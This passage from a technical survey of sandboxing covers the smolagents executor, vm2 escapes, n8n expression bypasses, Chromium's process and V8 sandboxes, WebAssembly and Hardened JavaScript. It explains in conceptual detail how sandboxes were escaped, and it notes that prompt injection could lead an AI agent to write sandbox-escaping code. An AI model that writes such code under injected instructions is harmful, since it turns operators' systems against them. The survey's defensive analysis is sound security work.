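CVE-2025-9959 followed in September. The executor did not fully check special attributes, whose names begin and end with two underscores and which give access to Python's internals. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) notes that an attacker would need prompt injection to make the agent write the malicious code, and lists a severity score of 7.6 from the security company JFrog. According to Aikido (2025), another security company, version 1.21.0 fixed the flaw by blocking any special method not on an allowlist. A Hugging Face post announcing the release warned that the executor was still "not fully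 isolated".

That fix was incomplete. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026), published in March, describes another way to inject code despite the new check and states that Hugging Face did not respond to an early warning. The scores again vary widely. *CVE-2026-4963* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 6.3 under version 3 of the scoring system and 2.1 under version 4, while Tenable's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026) lists 10 under version 3.

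A second 2026 advisory, in GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Smolagents package*, concerns network access. If a developer allows a library that makes web requests, the agent's code can use it to contact internal services that outsiders can't reach. The executor checks whether the code may import the library but doesn't restrict which addresses the code then contacts. Snyk's *smolagents@1.25.0*, which covers the version released in May 2026, listed no fixed version for either 2026 flaw.

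### What the executor is for now

Hugging Face has become much blunter about the executor's limits. The 2025 guide called it "more secure" than the normal interpreter but acknowledged that no local Python sandbox could be completely secure. The project page for version 1.26.0 states that it "is not a security sandbox" and that developers must not use it for untrusted code. The executor can still prevent some accidents. According to Hugging Face's reference manual, *Python code executors*, it runs code with restricted imports and built-in functions, gives that code access to the agent's tools, and keeps variables from one step to the next.

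The warning is easy to miss. The first example on the project page does not select an external sandbox, even though it gives an agent a web-search tool, which exposes it to prompt injection.

Hugging Face recommends running untrusted code in a Docker container or a cloud service, much as Stinner recommended an external sandbox in 2013. According to the 2025 guide, smolagents does not send the developer's credentials to the remote sandbox, so code there cannot call a model on behalf of a second agent. As a workaround, Hugging Face suggests running the whole group of agents inside the sandbox and passing in an access token, but this gives the code that the sandbox is supposed to contain potential access to the token.

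The connection between the host and the sandbox also needs protection. GitLab's *CVE-2025-14931* (2025) describes a flaw in how smolagents' remote executor handled pickle, a Python format for turning objects into data. Rebuilding an object from pickle data can run code, so if a host accepts this data from a sandbox, sandboxed code may be able to run on the host. By version 1.26.0, the remote executors used the safer JSON format by default and raised an error for any object that JSON could not safely represent. Developers can turn pickle back on, but the manual advises this only if they fully trust the environment that runs the code.

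## JavaScript on servers: vm2 and n8n

Node.js runs JavaScript outside the browser, mostly on servers, and gives programs access to files, the network and other processes. Many server products let customers add their own small scripts. Around 2014 the developer Patrik Simek started vm2, a library that runs such scripts inside the same Node.js process as the product. Like pysandbox, vm2 is an in-process sandbox written in the language it is meant to confine, but vm2 became popular. The package site Socket counted about 1.2 million downloads a week when version 3.11.5 was current.

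### How vm2 works

JavaScript code gets its basic types, such as those for lists, errors and functions, from a set of global objects. Node.js can create a second set in the same process, and vm2 gives that set to untrusted code, leaving out the objects that control the machine.

A second set of globals is not enough to contain untrusted code. If the host passes the code a customer record, that record still belongs to the host's set and links to its type. Through that link, the code can reach the host's built-in function for turning text into a running program, and a program made that way has the host's full access. The vm2 documentation includes an example in which one line of untrusted code gets past Node.js's own separation this way and shuts down the host.

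vm2 therefore puts a proxy around every object that crosses between the two sides. A proxy is a JavaScript object that stands in for another one and runs chosen code whenever a program reads, changes or calls it. If untrusted code looks up the type of the customer record, the proxy returns the sandbox's own equivalent. If the code gives the host a function, vm2 wraps the function as well, so that anything the host later passes to it also gets a proxy. The developers call this layer the bridge.

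The bridge is meant to provide complete mediation for objects rather than files. A single host object that crosses into the sandbox without a proxy can be enough for an escape, and objects can cross in ways that don't look like passing a value.

### Errors, promises and callbacks

When a host function fails, it throws an error object, which travels back through its callers until some code catches it. That code may be in the sandbox, so vm2 rewrites the untrusted code before it runs to make each catch block first send the error through a cleaning function.

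The cleaning function has to check every place where an error can hold another object. According to vm2's *Changelog*, version 3.11.0 extended it to errors that contain a list of other errors. It still did not check the property that records an error's cause, so a host object stored there came through uncleaned. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* describes a third gap, found after the developers fixed that one. To avoid infinite loops, the function skipped any error it had already seen, so when the same error appeared twice, the untrusted code received the uncleaned version.

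vm2 also has to guard promises. A promise represents a result that will arrive later, and code attaches functions to it, known as callbacks, for the engine to call when the result or an error arrives. Such an error never passes through a catch block, so vm2 has to clean what the callbacks receive. In CVE-2026-22709, from January 2026, vm2 failed to do this consistently. It used its own kind of promise alongside the standard one and, according to *JavaScript Sandbox vm2*, a report on the German technology news site heise, filtered the callbacks only on its own kind. A short patch added the missing filter.

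Callbacks are functions that one side supplies and the other side calls, and the host can call one without the host's author realising. JavaScript lets a program redefine basic operations, including adding an entry to a list. Some of vm2's protective code kept temporary notes in an ordinary list, so untrusted code could redefine how lists accept entries and receive a host object from that protective code. The fix in 3.11.2 stores the entries in a way that untrusted code can't intercept. The developers also wrote down a general rule that the bridge's internal storage must never run sandbox code, then had to fix the same pattern in another file two releases later.

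Stinner had a similar problem in Python, where untrusted code could alter the table of built-in functions that pysandbox relied on. In both cases, the sandbox and the untrusted code share the same basic language features.

### Discontinuation and revival

Escapes from vm2 were frequent well before its developers abandoned it. In February 2021 a user, Cris, listed eight earlier escapes from the project's public bug reports and asked for formal advisories to warn people installing vulnerable versions. CSA's *Critical Vulnerabilities in vm2 Library* (2023), an April alert from Singapore's cybersecurity agency, covered two critical escapes. One affected versions up to 3.9.15 and the other affected versions up to 3.9.16, so version 3.9.16 fixed the first but was still vulnerable to the second.

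Simek discontinued vm2 in July 2023. The notice warned users of critical security issues and recommended moving to another library, isolated-vm. Semgrep's *New Sandbox Escape Affecting Popular nodejs Sandbox library vm2* counts eight advisories in the preceding year, seven of them within four months. According to a contributor it cites, XmiliaH, Node.js intercepted some calls from the sandbox before vm2 could wrap their arguments. If so, the developers could not have fixed the problem within vm2.

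Simek nevertheless revived vm2 in October 2025 under the title "Resurrection". heise found no stated reason for the change of mind. CVE-2026-22709, a flaw rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, followed three months later, and a much larger group of flaws followed in May 2026.

| Release | Advisories closed | One of the problems fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.11.0 | 13 | Untrusted code could change the host's basic types |
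| 3.11.1 | 1 | A script could create a second sandbox with looser rules than its own |
| 3.11.2 | 3 | An earlier fix still left vm2's internal state within reach |
| 3.11.3 | 1 | Errors got through uncleaned in one kind of asynchronous function |
| 3.11.4 | 10 | The check added in 3.11.1 missed an equivalent configuration |

The changelog therefore gives 28 advisories for the five releases. GitLab's entries date them to May. Its *CVE-2026-44004* (2026), on a flaw fixed in 3.11.0, is dated 7 May, and its *CVE-2026-47137* (2026), on one fixed in 3.11.4, is dated 29 May. Other counts are lower. The changelog lists ten flaws for 3.11.4, but heise's *Node.js* names eight, four of them with the maximum score of 10. Another critical escape, CVE-2026-26956, became public on 4 May but belongs to an earlier release, 3.10.5, so some totals for the month may include it.

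All three advisories in 3.11.2 concerned work done for 3.11.0. One fix was incomplete, and two others opened new escapes. The check from 3.11.1 was also incomplete. It rejected one contradictory pair of settings, but omitting one of the two had the same effect and passed. The developers widened the check in 3.11.4, but GitLab lists another form of the setting that got past the wider version.

A rising number of advisories doesn't prove that vm2 became less safe, because the revived project actively looks for flaws. It records each known kind of attack, adds tests for it and attacks its own releases before publishing them. When heise reported on 3.11.4, the developers had not warned of any attacks using the flaws. The repeated bypasses are stronger evidence against the design than the number of advisories, because they show that developers who understood a particular flaw still failed to fix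 every version of it.

### New WebAssembly features

Some of the 2026 escapes depended on features newer than the original guards. CVE-2026-26956 used a feature of Node.js 25 that lets WebAssembly, a low-level code format that Node.js runs alongside JavaScript, catch JavaScript errors. vm2 cleaned errors by rewriting the catch blocks in JavaScript source, and WebAssembly code has no such blocks. vm2 now removes the feature inside the sandbox.

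OSV's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026) is inconsistent about which installations were vulnerable. Its title limits the flaw to Node.js 25 and its description names only vm2 3.10.4, but its machine-readable range covers every version before 3.10.5. An automated scanner that uses the range will flag installations that the description leaves out. The practical advice is the same either way, because the older versions have other known escapes.

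CVE-2026-47210 involved another addition, which lets WebAssembly code wait for promises. Its promises linked directly to the host's promise type, with no proxy between, so the existing guards on promises never ran. The feature was experimental in Node.js 24 and on by default in Node.js 26. The developers removed its two entry points from the sandbox in version 3.11.4. Some accounts place the flaw in June because OSV's *CVE-2026-47210* (2026) is dated 12 June, but it was fixed in the same release as the flaw that GitLab listed on 29 May.

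GitLab then listed another escape on Node.js 26, through a different WebAssembly function that also returns a promise. A separate flaw on the same version didn't require WebAssembly, because an internal change to how the engine tracks modified promise functions had made one of vm2's guards unreliable.

Removing features by name is a denylist, and each new version of Node.js can add something that isn't on it. Operators who upgrade Node.js to fix known flaws in the engine may therefore also give untrusted code a new way past vm2.

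### n8n and the checking of syntax trees

n8n is a tool for building automated workflows, and many of its users connect AI models to email, databases and other services with it. A workflow consists of steps, and users can fill in a step's settings with short JavaScript expressions. For example, an expression might take a customer's name from one step and put it into the message that the next step sends. Anyone who may edit a workflow can write expressions, so n8n has to run code from people who should not control the server.

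n8n's original method, now called the legacy engine, was to check a syntax tree. A parser turns an expression into a tree of operations, in which reading a property of an object is one kind of branch. n8n goes through the tree and changes each of these branches into a call to a checking function. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-86076* explains that the function refuses forbidden names, such as the one that leads from an object to its type. n8n then turns the tree back into JavaScript and runs it.

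Checking a syntax tree works better than checking text, because parsing removes spacing and spelling tricks. But whoever writes the checks must still predict how the engine will treat every construction in the language. smolagents' Python executor carries out each operation itself and refuses any it doesn't support, whereas n8n's legacy engine passes the rewritten expression to the full JavaScript engine, so anything the rewriting misses runs normally.

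Rapid7, a security company, describes CVE-2025-68613 as a lack of isolation. Under some conditions, n8n evaluated expressions without enough separation from the underlying runtime, so a logged-in user could run any code with the n8n process's permissions. The flaw went back to version 0.211.0. n8n fixed it in 1.120.4, 1.121.1 and 1.122.0 but kept the tree-checking design.

In January 2026 JFrog published CVE-2026-1470, which relied on `with`, an outdated JavaScript statement that changes how the engine looks up plain names. The checks did not account for this statement. They covered forbidden names where an expression read a property, but `with` allowed the same name to appear as an ordinary variable.

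CVE-2026-25049, published in February, bypassed the fixes for CVE-2025-68613. The function that checked property names relied on every name being text. JavaScript also accepts other values as property names and converts them to text when it uses them, so a value could pass the check and then become a forbidden name. n8n's source code declared the name as text, but in TypeScript, whose type declarations are removed before the program runs.

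The checks failed on property names again in July. NVD's *CVE-2026-65591 Detail* places the flaw in the code that handles computed property names, which an expression works out while running. The legacy engine was still the default in the affected versions. Versions 1.123.64, 2.29.8 and 2.30.1 fixed the flaw.

Two later flaws let expressions tamper with the checking machinery itself. In CVE-2026-86076, n8n kept the checking function in an ordinary property that an expression could overwrite, after which forbidden names passed the check. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86083* (September 2026) describes a standard function that n8n used when generating the rewritten source. An expression could replace that function and so insert its own code into later output. Java's Security Manager was also within reach of the code it was meant to restrict.

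n8n also lets users write whole steps in Python, and checked those with a syntax tree too. JFrog's CVE-2026-0863, published with the January flaw, got past this check partly by means of Python's text formatting, which can read an object's attributes when their names appear inside a piece of text. In the tree, such a lookup is only a string. The damage depended on where n8n ran the Python code. In the internal mode it ran alongside n8n itself, while the external mode put it in a separate container, where an escape reached much less.

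Exploiting any of these flaws required an account with permission to edit workflows, which limits who can attack. But an AI assistant that builds workflows for a user writes expressions with that user's permissions, and a prompt injection could influence what it writes.

### What replaced the legacy engine

n8n has since moved its server to V8 isolates. V8 is the JavaScript engine inside Node.js, and an isolate is a separate instance of it with its own memory for objects. Code in one isolate cannot hold a reference to an object in another. The host has to copy data in, or provide particular functions that the code may call. Links between objects therefore end at the edge of the isolate, so following a record to its type leads only to the isolate's own copy. The library isolated-vm makes isolates available to Node.js programs, and n8n built its new expression runtime on it.

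According to n8n's *Expression engine*, the isolate-based engine has been the server's default since version 2.35.0, and the company plans to deprecate the legacy engine. Earlier versions default to the legacy engine, including the 1.x series, for which n8n was still issuing security fixes in September. Operators can also choose QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine compiled to WebAssembly.

The change does not yet cover the editor, where the browser still uses the legacy engine by default to preview the results of expressions as a user builds a workflow. If a colleague opens a shared workflow that contains a harmful expression, it could therefore run in their browser without isolation from the rest of the page. Version 2.41.0 added the option to use QuickJS in the editor, which n8n strongly recommends.

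Isolates leave several things exposed, starting with the connection to the host. Expressions need the workflow's data, so n8n needs code outside the isolate to answer requests for it. Corgea's *n8n* describes a flaw in how the new engine handled requests for list elements. An expression could obtain a reference to one of the host's built-in objects and change properties that other objects in the main process inherit. The result was a denial of service on both self-hosted and cloud installations. This was an escape, but a less severe one than the legacy flaws, which let an attacker run any code. Though only one case, it fits the argument that isolates have fewer connections to the host to get wrong and that a mistake in one of them exposes less.

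An isolate also shares an operating-system process with its host. An attacker who corrupts V8's memory can cross the boundary between isolates and gain the ambient authority of the whole process. V8 therefore needs to be updated promptly, but according to vm2's documentation, isolated-vm is in maintenance mode and its V8 updates are manual.

Separate memory doesn't stop code from running too long or using too much memory either. n8n also limits each evaluation to five seconds and each sandbox to 128 mebibytes of memory.

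n8n acts on the value that an expression returns. If an expression sets the address for an outgoing message, a hostile expression can return the wrong address without escaping the sandbox, and n8n will send the message there with its own credentials. This makes n8n a confused deputy, which only a restriction on the sending step can prevent.

### vm2 as one layer among several

vm2's documentation now warns that researchers keep finding escapes and that more are likely. For code from completely untrusted sources it strongly recommends stronger isolation. It still describes a narrower use, for scripts from fairly trusted authors, such as vetted plug-ins, where the operator also restricts files, the network and resources from outside and keeps up with security releases.

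The main argument for this use is convenience. The proxies let a script work with the host's objects directly and get results immediately. With a separate process, the host has to convert data going in and out, and containers and virtual machines take longer to start and use more resources. Simek's recommended successor is itself in maintenance mode, so moving to it is not an obvious long-term solution. vm2 also stops many accidents, as well as attackers who don't have a current exploit.

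The outer layer has to enforce resource limits in particular, because vm2's own are weak. Its time limit applies only while the host waits for the script's first run, not to code the engine schedules for later. The limit also cannot interrupt a single large memory request, which is enough to crash the host. Version 3.11.0 added a cap on such requests, but it is off by default, and GitLab later listed two other ways of requesting memory that the cap did not cover. Stinner removed pysandbox's time limit because of a similar weakness.

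Configuration can undo the remaining protection. One setting gives scripts nearly all of Node.js's built-in modules, including those that open files and start other programs. According to vm2's documentation, this is intentional and the result should not be considered a sandbox. Before version 3.12.1, vm2's denylist of dangerous modules omitted the one that starts programs, which GitLab nevertheless lists as a flaw. Operators who use vm2 as an inner layer should allow only the modules a script needs and keep any credentials the script must not have out of the process.

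## Web browsers: separate processes and code without default access

A browser has vm2's problem on a much larger scale, because it runs scripts from every site its user visits. Early browsers ran those scripts in the same process as everything else, including the code that decoded images and saved files. To protect local files, the browser relied on the script engine giving web pages no way to open them. But an attacker who found a memory error in the engine or an image decoder could make the process run their own machine code. That code had the browser's ambient authority, so it could read the user's files or install malware.

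Google released Chrome in 2008, having designed it on the assumption that such errors would keep occurring. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, runs the most error-prone code in processes with few rights. In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, Barth, Jackson and Reis took 129 flaws disclosed in other browsers over the preceding year and worked out where each would have occurred in Chromium. Of the 54 that let an attacker run arbitrary code, they estimated that Chromium's design would have contained the attack in 38 cases, or about 70%.

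### The renderer and the broker

A renderer process reads web pages, decodes images and runs JavaScript. The browser process manages windows, files and saved passwords, and starts the renderers. Chromium's document *Sandbox*, which mainly covers the Windows version, calls the browser process the broker because it carries out permitted operations for the renderers. A separate process now handles network connections, with a weaker sandbox than the renderers'.

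The operating system enforces the restrictions. Every Windows process has a token, which records the user and groups it acts for. Chromium removes so much from a renderer's token that Windows denies the renderer access to almost every existing file. Further settings stop the renderer from starting other programs, using the clipboard or sending messages to other applications' windows. The browser process opens nearly every resource the renderer needs and passes the renderer a handle, which is the Windows equivalent of a file descriptor and works as a capability.

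Some code in the renderer was written to call Windows directly. Chromium intercepts certain calls inside the renderer and forwards them to the broker, which checks them against rules fixed before the renderer started. Hostile code can skip the interception, but its call then reaches Windows with the restricted token and fails. According to Chromium, the interception provides compatibility and no security. By contrast, Java's Security Manager, pysandbox and vm2 all relied for security on checks inside the process they were meant to restrict.

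The broker also avoids handling risky data where it can. In the original design, the browser process downloads a website's icon but sends it to a renderer for decoding, then copies the decoded image to the screen. Exploiting a flaw in the image decoder therefore compromises only a renderer.

### How a file upload works

Suppose a user attaches a photo of a receipt to a message in a webmail page. The page's script cannot open the photo or look through the user's folders, so the upload takes several steps:

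1. The user clicks the attachment button, and the renderer asks the browser process for a file chooser.
2. The browser process opens the chooser in a window that the page cannot read or control, and the user picks the photo.
3. The browser process adds the photo to its list of files that this renderer may upload, and tells the renderer which file the user chose.
4. When the user sends the message, the renderer asks the network process to include the photo. The network process asks the browser process whether this renderer may use it.
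5. The browser process finds the photo on the list, opens it and passes the open file to the network process, which sends it.

If an attacker has taken over the renderer, the renderer can request the password file in step 4. The browser process denies the request because the user never picked that file. It can also shut the renderer down, since a renderer working normally would not make such a request. The user doesn't have to answer a separate permission prompt, because choosing the photo grants access only to that photo.

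The list is not quite a capability in Hardy's sense, because the renderer still names a file by its location and the browser process checks whether that renderer may use it. In the original design, the permission covered everything in the renderer, even if only one of the sites loaded there needed the file.

The answer can also depend on which process appears to have sent the request. When a change was proposed in May 2026, the code approved uploads from the browser process without checking the list. Jaju (2026), in *Validate file uploads using unguessable tokens*, proposed giving each of these uploads a random token tied to one file, and approving the upload only if the token matched the file. This is closer to a capability, because the request itself would carry the permission. A reviewer, Hiroshige Hayashizaki, pointed out that the code meant to add the tokens would not receive every request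 from the browser process, which shows that complete mediation is difficult even when the checks are in the right process. Hayashizaki preferred to add the tokens where each upload starts, so that it would be clear who had authorised it and why.

Attackers who control a renderer have good reason to target the broker because it has the powers they lack. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a flaw that let a compromised renderer trick the browser into reading local files. The flaw had been in the code for more than 13 years when an AI tool found it in early 2026. The browser was a confused deputy, and restricting the renderer further would not, by itself, have fixed the flaw. Barth and colleagues had noticed the same problem in older browsers. Of the 11 code-execution flaws that would have been in Chromium's privileged part, eight came from poor checking of what the browser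 passed to the operating system.

To reduce this risk, the browser process should base its decisions on its own records. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* gives the password manager as an example. The password manager chooses which passwords to release using the browser's record of the page a renderer is showing, so a compromised renderer can't change the choice by misreporting the page.

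Chromium's sandbox does little to protect availability. On Windows, it could limit a renderer's use of the processor, memory and disk, but according to Chromium it currently does not. Chromium's *Security for Agents*, a guide for AI agents that look for flaws in the browser, excludes crashes and exhausted resources from its definition of a security bug. This is reasonable for a browser because the user can close a misbehaving tab, but a server that runs code for many customers needs resource limits.

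### Site Isolation and Spectre

The 2008 design protected the user's computer from websites but not websites from each other. One renderer could hold pages from several sites, such as a webmail page and the advertisement inside it. An attacker who took over the renderer could obtain the user's cookies and saved passwords for every site.

Site Isolation limits each renderer to a single site. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) defines a site as a protocol plus a registered domain name, so two subdomains of example.com can share a process. The browser process records which site each renderer belongs to and refuses any renderer's requests for another site's data. Google planned Site Isolation as a defence against flaws in the renderer. It became urgent in 2018 when researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that works even if the browser has no flaws.

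Spectre exploits the way processors save time by predicting which instructions come next and running them early. Suppose a script tries to read item 5,000 in a list of ten. The engine's check will block the read, but the processor may predict that the check will pass and fetch whatever is at that place in memory. It discards the result once the prediction proves wrong, but the early work still changes what is in the cache, a small store of recently used data. The script can detect that change by timing later operations, and so obtain data that the engine correctly blocked it from reading.

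Browser makers first tried making their clocks less precise, but scripts can build other clocks in many ways or amplify the time differences. They also changed their compilers to block the early reads. These changes slowed some workloads by up to 15% and still missed some variants. Chrome's JavaScript team concluded that the compiler approach was impractical. Site Isolation is designed on the assumption that a script may read everything in its process, so it keeps other sites' data out of that process. Mozilla came to the same view for Firefox. The Hacker News (2021) quotes Mozilla engineer Anny Gakhokidze as saying that only the operating system's separation of processes could provide the necessary protection.

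Separate processes alone don't achieve this, because web pages may load images and scripts from other sites. A hostile page could request a bank's account data as if it were an image. The image would fail to display, but the data would be in the hostile page's process. Chrome therefore blocks some types of file that come from other sites, including web pages and JSON, a format many sites use for data. Because many servers label files wrongly, Chrome also examines the start of each response and lets it through if the label looks doubtful. This check reduces the share of responses that Chrome blocks from 20% to less than 1%. Because the filter allows responses by default, it can miss sensitive data that a site has mislabelled.

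Reis and colleagues measured the overhead of Site Isolation over two weeks in October 2018 by comparing equal-sized groups of Chrome users on Windows with and without it.

| Measure | Without Site Isolation | With Site Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Memory per renderer, median | 87.2 MB | 42.3 MB |
| Total browser memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Time until a page shows content, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms |
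| The same when going back or forward, 25th percentile | 177 ms | 227 ms |

Site Isolation increased total memory use by 9–13%, much less than it increased the number of processes, because each process did less work. But one page that needed ten renderers used 89% more memory when it was the only page open. Building Site Isolation took five years and changed or added about 450,000 lines of code.

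In the six months after Google deployed Site Isolation, it received two reports of flaws that let one site read another's pages, down from nine in the previous six months. Site Isolation also mitigated both new flaws. These numbers are small, but between 2014 and 2018 researchers had reported 94 flaws of a kind that Site Isolation should mitigate.

Some data remains exposed. Images and media from other sites still enter the renderer, and stopping attacks that read across processes or from the kernel requires fixes in the operating system or the processor. Coverage is narrower on phones because they have less memory. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* states that Chrome has isolated all sites on desktop computers since version 67, but that on Android it has isolated only sites that users log into, since version 77. Reis and colleagues warn that other software running untrusted code,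 such as databases that run SQL queries, may have the same problem.

### The V8 sandbox

Site Isolation limits what an attacker gains from a compromised renderer. The V8 sandbox is meant to make renderers harder to compromise through flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to V8's developers, every Chrome exploit caught in real attacks between 2021 and 2023 started with a memory corruption flaw in a renderer, and 60% of those flaws were in V8.

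Rewriting V8 in a language that prevents memory errors would not solve the problem, because a logic mistake in V8's compiler can still produce machine code that corrupts memory. V8 compiles frequently used JavaScript into machine code while the script runs, and omits checks that seem unnecessary. If the compiler wrongly assumes that a list keeps its length during an operation, it may omit a check, and the machine code can corrupt memory when the script shortens the list partway through. *The V8 Sandbox* (Groß, 2026) describes the project's response as a shift from trying to make the compiler correct to containing the damage when it isn't.

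The sandbox reserves a region of memory, currently one terabyte of address space, for most of the objects that scripts use. Objects in this region refer to each other by their distance from its start, so even a corrupted reference still points inside the region. They refer to anything outside by an index into a protected table, much as a Unix process refers to an open file by a file descriptor. V8's developers measured a slowdown of about 1% or less on typical workloads.

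Chromium's *V8 Sandbox* assumes that an attacker can change anything inside the sandbox's memory region at any time and can also read memory outside it, for example with an attack like Spectre. The sandbox is designed only to prevent harmful changes outside the region, not to keep that memory secret, so Chrome still needs Site Isolation to keep other sites' data out of the process.

The sandbox can fail if trusted code outside the region uses a value from inside without checking it. Suppose trusted code reads one number to decide how much memory to set aside and another to decide how much data to copy there. An attacker can change the second number so that the copy runs past the end of that memory. Bars, Schloegel and Bernhard (2025) built a tool to find such mistakes by altering values as trusted code reads them from the region. They found 19 security bugs that let an attacker bypass the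 sandbox, as reported in *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection*.

Google began paying researchers for bypasses of the V8 sandbox in April 2024, when V8's developers compared it to a beta release and said it was not yet a strong security boundary. In mid-2025, Chrome Security (2025) reported that the bypasses were mostly known issues and easily fixed problems in older code. By the end of that year, according to Chromium's *Quarterly Updates* (2026), the team had written a verifier to ensure that V8's bytecode, an intermediate form of a script, cannot corrupt memory outside the region, and planned to ship it later where performance allowed. In the second quarter of 2026, Google and Microsoft started work on a much stronger Windows sandbox for the whole renderer.

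The assumption that the engine will have flaws still looks sound. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 releases combined, after it started using AI tools to find and fix them. These bugs were spread across the browser, not just V8.

Some servers use the V8 sandbox too. Cloudflare runs many customers' scripts in V8 isolates within a shared process, where memory corruption could let one script access another's memory. Cloudflare's *Safe in the sandbox* describes a second protection, in which the processor marks each isolate's memory with one of about 12 keys. Trying to read memory with a different key kills the script. A random isolate has about a one in 12 chance of sharing the attacker's key, so this catches roughly 92% of attempts.

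### WebAssembly: a module and its imports

Chromium has to take powers away from the renderer because an ordinary process starts with its user's rights. A WebAssembly module, a program that developers can compile from languages such as C and Rust, starts with none of those rights. WebAssembly's instructions can calculate, use the module's own memory and call functions, but none of them opens a file or a network connection.

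A WebAssembly module's memory is separate from its host's. Each address in the module is a position within a block of memory assigned by the runtime, which prevents access beyond the end of the block. Before running a module, the runtime also checks that its instructions follow WebAssembly's rules. Bars and colleagues describe how Firefox uses this isolation to contain libraries that read fonts and decode audio. Mozilla compiles the libraries to WebAssembly, so a memory error in one should not corrupt the rest of the browser.

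A module can affect things outside its memory only by calling imports, which are functions the host supplies when it loads the module. The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) defines a standard set of imports for files, clocks and other services. For example, a company might run a customer's module to summarise sales reports. The host could open the reports directory and give the module a reference to it, but supply no network functions.

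| The module tries to | Result |
|---|---|
| Open a report in the directory | The runtime looks up the directory reference, opens the report and returns a reference to it |
| Open the password file by its full path | Refused, because every path must start from a directory the module has a reference to |
| Leave the directory through its parent or a link | Refused when the runtime works out where the path leads |
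| Guess the number of a file the host has open | Fails, because the number refers only to the module's own table of references |
| Contact a server | Impossible, because the module has no function to call; a module that requires one fails to load |

The host decides what to grant, and the module can't refer to anything else, so the host doesn't need a list of forbidden files or addresses. The runtime still has to correctly enforce the limits of any directory the host grants, so this design moves some of the checking into the runtime without removing it.

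### Object capabilities in JavaScript: from Caja to Hardened JavaScript

The object-capability model applies the same idea within a programming language. Code can use an object only if it started with a reference to it, created it, or received the reference from code that already had it. This lets hosts grant very narrow permissions. If a plug-in needs to write to a log, the host can pass it a function that adds one line, rather than giving it access to the log file. The host can also put a switch in that function so it can withdraw the permission later.

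Ordinary JavaScript does not follow these rules. Any script in a web page can reach global objects that control the page and make network requests, and can change the built-in types that other scripts use. In the late 2000s Google developed Caja to let websites include other people's scripts safely. Caja rewrote the scripts so they could use only the objects the website gave them. It also supplied restricted substitutes for the browser's objects, so a script could change its own part of a page without reaching the rest. Yahoo and MySpace adopted early versions, and Google used Caja in products such as Google Sites and Apps Script.

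Google archived Caja in January 2021, saying that the project had not kept up with research on web security and that Google engineers and outside researchers had reported several vulnerabilities. Caja's developers had to account for every browser feature that might give a script more access, and browsers kept adding features. Java's maintainers had faced a similar burden as their library grew. Browsers had also gained a simpler alternative, a frame with restricted permissions that keeps an outside script away from the main page. Apps Script had already switched from Caja to such frames.

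Some of Caja's ideas survive in Hardened JavaScript, which developers at the software company Agoric and elsewhere maintain. It covers the language but not the browser's page objects, so its developers have much less to keep up with. The host first freezes JavaScript's built-in objects so that no code can change them. This prevents escapes like the one from vm2 in which untrusted code redefined how lists accept entries. Untrusted code then runs in a compartment, which has its own global objects and no access to files or the network unless the host grants it. The host can also freeze its own objects before sharing them.

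JavaScript suits this model better than CPython does because it has no link from a function to the function's private variables, while CPython has one. Any JavaScript function does link to the built-in tool for turning text into a program. vm2 had to guard that link, and Hardened JavaScript disables it.

Freezing the built-in objects breaks some existing libraries that modify them. The host can also share too much. In a web page, for example, the object for one paragraph links to the whole document, so a script that receives that object can change everything on the page. Java's internal classes had the same weakness. Hardened JavaScript does not protect availability either, because a compartment shares its host's thread and can block it with an endless loop.

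### What can still go wrong

A WebAssembly module may have no access of its own, but the process that runs it usually does, and a flaw in the runtime can give the module that ambient authority. In 2023 Wasmtime's developers fixed a compiler error in the widely used runtime that let modules on common Intel and AMD processors read and write outside their memory. Browsers limit the damage from such flaws by running WebAssembly inside the renderer, and server operators can put the runtime in a process with few rights. The host also has to secure every connection between WebAssembly and its surroundings, which vm2 failed to do when Node.js added new WebAssembly features.

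Capabilities don't stop Spectre, because it reads memory without using a reference. Hardened JavaScript withholds the clock from compartments by default, which makes the attack's timing measurements harder, but browser makers found it difficult to remove every source of precise time. It is safer to keep secrets out of any process that runs untrusted code.

Imports can also grant too much. If the host supplies a function that runs shell commands, the module has whatever access the shell has, no matter how well the runtime protects memory. A developer who gives a module access to their whole home directory may also be giving it their passwords and keys. Permissions can be dangerous in combination. The sales module could do little harm with the reports alone, but if the host added unrestricted network access, the module could send them to anyone.

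Finally, WebAssembly protects the host from a module's memory errors but doesn't protect the module's own data. A C program compiled to WebAssembly can still write past the end of an array and overwrite other data in its memory. If the sales module has such a flaw and reads a report that an attacker has prepared, the attacker might be able to change the totals or make the module alter other reports in the directory. The runtime wouldn't stop this, because the module would be using only the access its host had granted.

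The host should therefore treat a module's output as untrusted. Firefox's system for isolating libraries marks the data they return as untrusted, which makes developers less likely to use it unchecked. A host that serves several customers can also start a fresh copy of the module for each one, with access to only that customer's files, so a malicious report from one customer cannot expose another customer's files.

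## Scripting languages inside database servers

Many database servers let users run scripts inside the server, next to the data. A script can go through a million records and return one number, which saves sending every record across the network. But the script runs with the server's ambient authority. Chromium can take away nearly all of a renderer's rights because a renderer needs so few, but a database server must be able to read and write its own files. The scripting language therefore has to do much of the work of containing a script.

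### PostgreSQL: trusted and untrusted languages

PostgreSQL, a widely used SQL database, lets users write functions in several languages and call them from queries. It labels a language trusted if administrators can safely let users they don't trust write functions in it, and untrusted otherwise. According to PostgreSQL's *PL/Perl*, a function in the trusted version of Perl cannot access the server process's internals or use its operating-system permissions.

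Trusted PL/Perl disables Perl operations that interact with the outside world, such as opening files and loading external modules. Crunchy Data's *Trusted and Untrusted PL/Perl*, a copy of a page from the PostgreSQL manual, gives the example of a function that writes a line to a temporary file. Trying to create this function fails because a validator detects the forbidden operation.

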